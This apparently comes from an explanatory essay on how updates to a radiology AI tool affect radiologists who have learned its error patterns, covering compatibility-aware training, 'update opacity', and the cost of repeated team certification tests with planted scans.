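In the earlier worked example of the scan reader, the careful reader has more to lose from an update than the reliant reader. The careful reader catches 42% of the tool's familiar errors but only 6% of errors on scans where they have learned to trust it. When an update fixes a familiar error, the reader's chance of a correct decision on that scan rises by 53.5 percentage points, from 42% to 95.5%. When it introduces an error on a trusted scan, the chance falls by 89.5 points. The update therefore has to fix about 17 old errors for every 10 it introduces to keep the careful reader's accuracy from falling. The reliant reader accepts nearly everything, so old and new errors do equal harm, and only the model's accuracy matters.

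A high compatibility score can be misleading when the tool is already accurate. In the earlier example, the model improved from 90% to 92% and the team got worse. Any update between those two accuracy levels would score at least 91%, even if every remaining error were new. Counting the new errors would give the hospital a clearer warning.

### What compatibility costs

To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add to the usual training penalty an extra one, weighted by λ, for errors on cases that the old version got right. If λ is 2, those errors count three times as much as others. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but increasing compatibility further made the model noticeably less accurate.

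Whether that price is worth paying depends on the numbers. Suppose the hospital's tool is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and the developer can replace it with any of three versions:

| | Version X | Version Y | Version Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old errors fixed | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| New errors introduced | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Model accuracy | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| Compatibility | 97.8% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| Careful team's accuracy at first | 91.6% | 90.7% | 91.0% |

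Z is less accurate than Y but better for the careful team, at least until the reader learns Y's new errors. X is better than both, even though it is less compatible than Z. A regulator that demanded the highest possible compatibility would make the team worse by requiring Z instead of X. A developer that looked only at accuracy and had no X to offer would also make the team worse, by choosing Y over Z.

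People also learn different things about the same tool, so *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the extra penalty to each user. In one set of simulated tests, this improved the tradeoff between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, though the benefit varied widely between users. But if every radiologist had a personal version of the tool, a team certificate for one radiologist would provide little evidence about another.

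### Updates that users can't see into

The developer could tell users what had changed instead of making the new version resemble the old one, but the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that this is often impossible. Users may be unable to understand how or why an update changed the model's behaviour, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity".

Ordinary explanations of AI output don't show how a new version differs from the old one. An explanation might show a radiologist which part of a scan led version 4 to mark the scan as suspicious, but it wouldn't show that version 3 would have cleared the same scan, or on which other scans the two versions differ.

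Hatherley considers several remedies, including explanations that compare the old and new versions, reports that track a model as it changes, and compatible updates. He finds serious limits in all of them. For instance, a side-by-side explanation would give a busy radiologist two accounts to read for each scan.

Bansal and colleagues are also doubtful about retraining users after each update. Experts may not have time if updates are frequent, and there may be too many changes to learn. The developer would also need an understandable summary of the changes, which often nobody can produce. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) nevertheless recommends better explanations of updates where compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

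Products can change faster than researchers can study them. beudamed, a database of medical devices, lists the twelfth supplement to ImageChecker's approval in February 2002, less than four years after the original approval. Supplements cover many kinds of changes, and that one altered only the labelling. The first of the three large studies of CAD did not appear until 2007, and it used mammograms from 2002 and earlier.

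### Few studies follow a team over time

Researchers could directly measure whether teams improve as people and models adapt to each other, but they rarely do. Moghaddam and Alipour's review, published this autumn, concludes that "almost nothing scores the loop". In 23 of the 50 works it covers, neither the people nor the AI system adapted. Some of the others measured how well a system estimated what people were doing, or how well people made a single decision, but hardly any measured whether the team improved over time.

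According to the review, a proper test would have the same people work with the same system over repeated sessions. In each session, researchers would compare the team with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. They would also track reliance throughout instead of measuring it once at the end.

The review covers only 50 works, chosen to represent different methods, so it can't show exactly how rare such studies are. It also doesn't include some evidence from outside its field, such as the colonoscopy studies. Still, it agrees with the rest of the evidence here, most of which comes from sessions lasting hours or from deployments not designed as experiments.

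One risk it identifies would not show up in a short test. Repeated exposure to AI advice can erode knowledge that people had and the AI lacked. A team might then seem to work together more smoothly each year while losing the reason to include a person.

### What repeated team tests would take

Defenders of the team view can accept all this and propose certificates that expire. The hospital would repeat the test after every material update, with new samples of both operators and cases. The cost depends on the number of sites, operators and updates.

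Suppose 40 hospitals use the same scan reader, and its developer releases four updates a year. Each hospital has five radiologists and screens 10,000 women a year, with two readings per woman, so each radiologist does about 1,000 readings a quarter.

The CAD studies suggest testing during real work, so the hospitals would plant old scans with known answers among the new ones. After each update, 30 radiologists chosen at random from across the network would each get 20 planted scans with wrong marks and 20 with right marks. That adds 1,200 readings per update, or 4,800 a year, equal to 0.6% of the network's 800,000 routine readings.

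Testing more readers matters more than giving each reader more scans. Suppose readers' true catch rates average 42% and typically differ from that average by 15 percentage points. Testing 30 readers on 20 wrong marks each would measure the average to within about 7 points. Testing three readers on 200 each would also take 600 readings, but the margin would be about 17 points, because three readers could easily be unusual.

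The result would describe the network as a whole and could miss one bad hospital. Testing all 200 radiologists after every update would give each hospital its own figure, accurate to within about 10 points, but would add 4% to each radiologist's reading load, which is a real but not unreasonable burden.

Good test cases would be harder to find. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the network would see about 2,000 cancers a year. A version that missed 8% of them would miss about 160. Those are the cases that matter most, and readers would have to share them.

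Time is the tighter limit. If forty scans are planted in a quarter's work, they already make up one in every 26, and a higher share might make readers suspicious. The test would therefore take the whole quarter, and its result would arrive just as the next version did. A randomised trial of patients' outcomes is conceivable for every version, because about 100,000 women would pass through the network each quarter, which matches MASAI's planned sample. But interval cancers take two years to count, and by then the developer would have released eight more versions.

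The developer could make these certificates far more useful by releasing one material update a year. Hospitals could finish the reader test in the first quarter, rely on the result for the next three, and repeat the test before the following release to see whether habits had changed. Two tests of 30 readers would add only 0.3% to the year's reading. Hospitals would also have to compare the results with several earlier versions, since small losses can add up across updates.

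Someone would have to decide which updates are material. The developer could run the old and new versions on the same verified scans and count the new errors, which costs little and needs no radiologists. A change in how the tool displays its marks should also count as material, because the Dutch experiment suggests that display can affect accuracy even when the model stays the same.

Waiting for the annual release would sometimes harm patients, for example if the tool had started to miss cancers on a new type of scanner. The developer should then release a fix immediately, but the hospitals would have no valid team certificate until they retested their readers.
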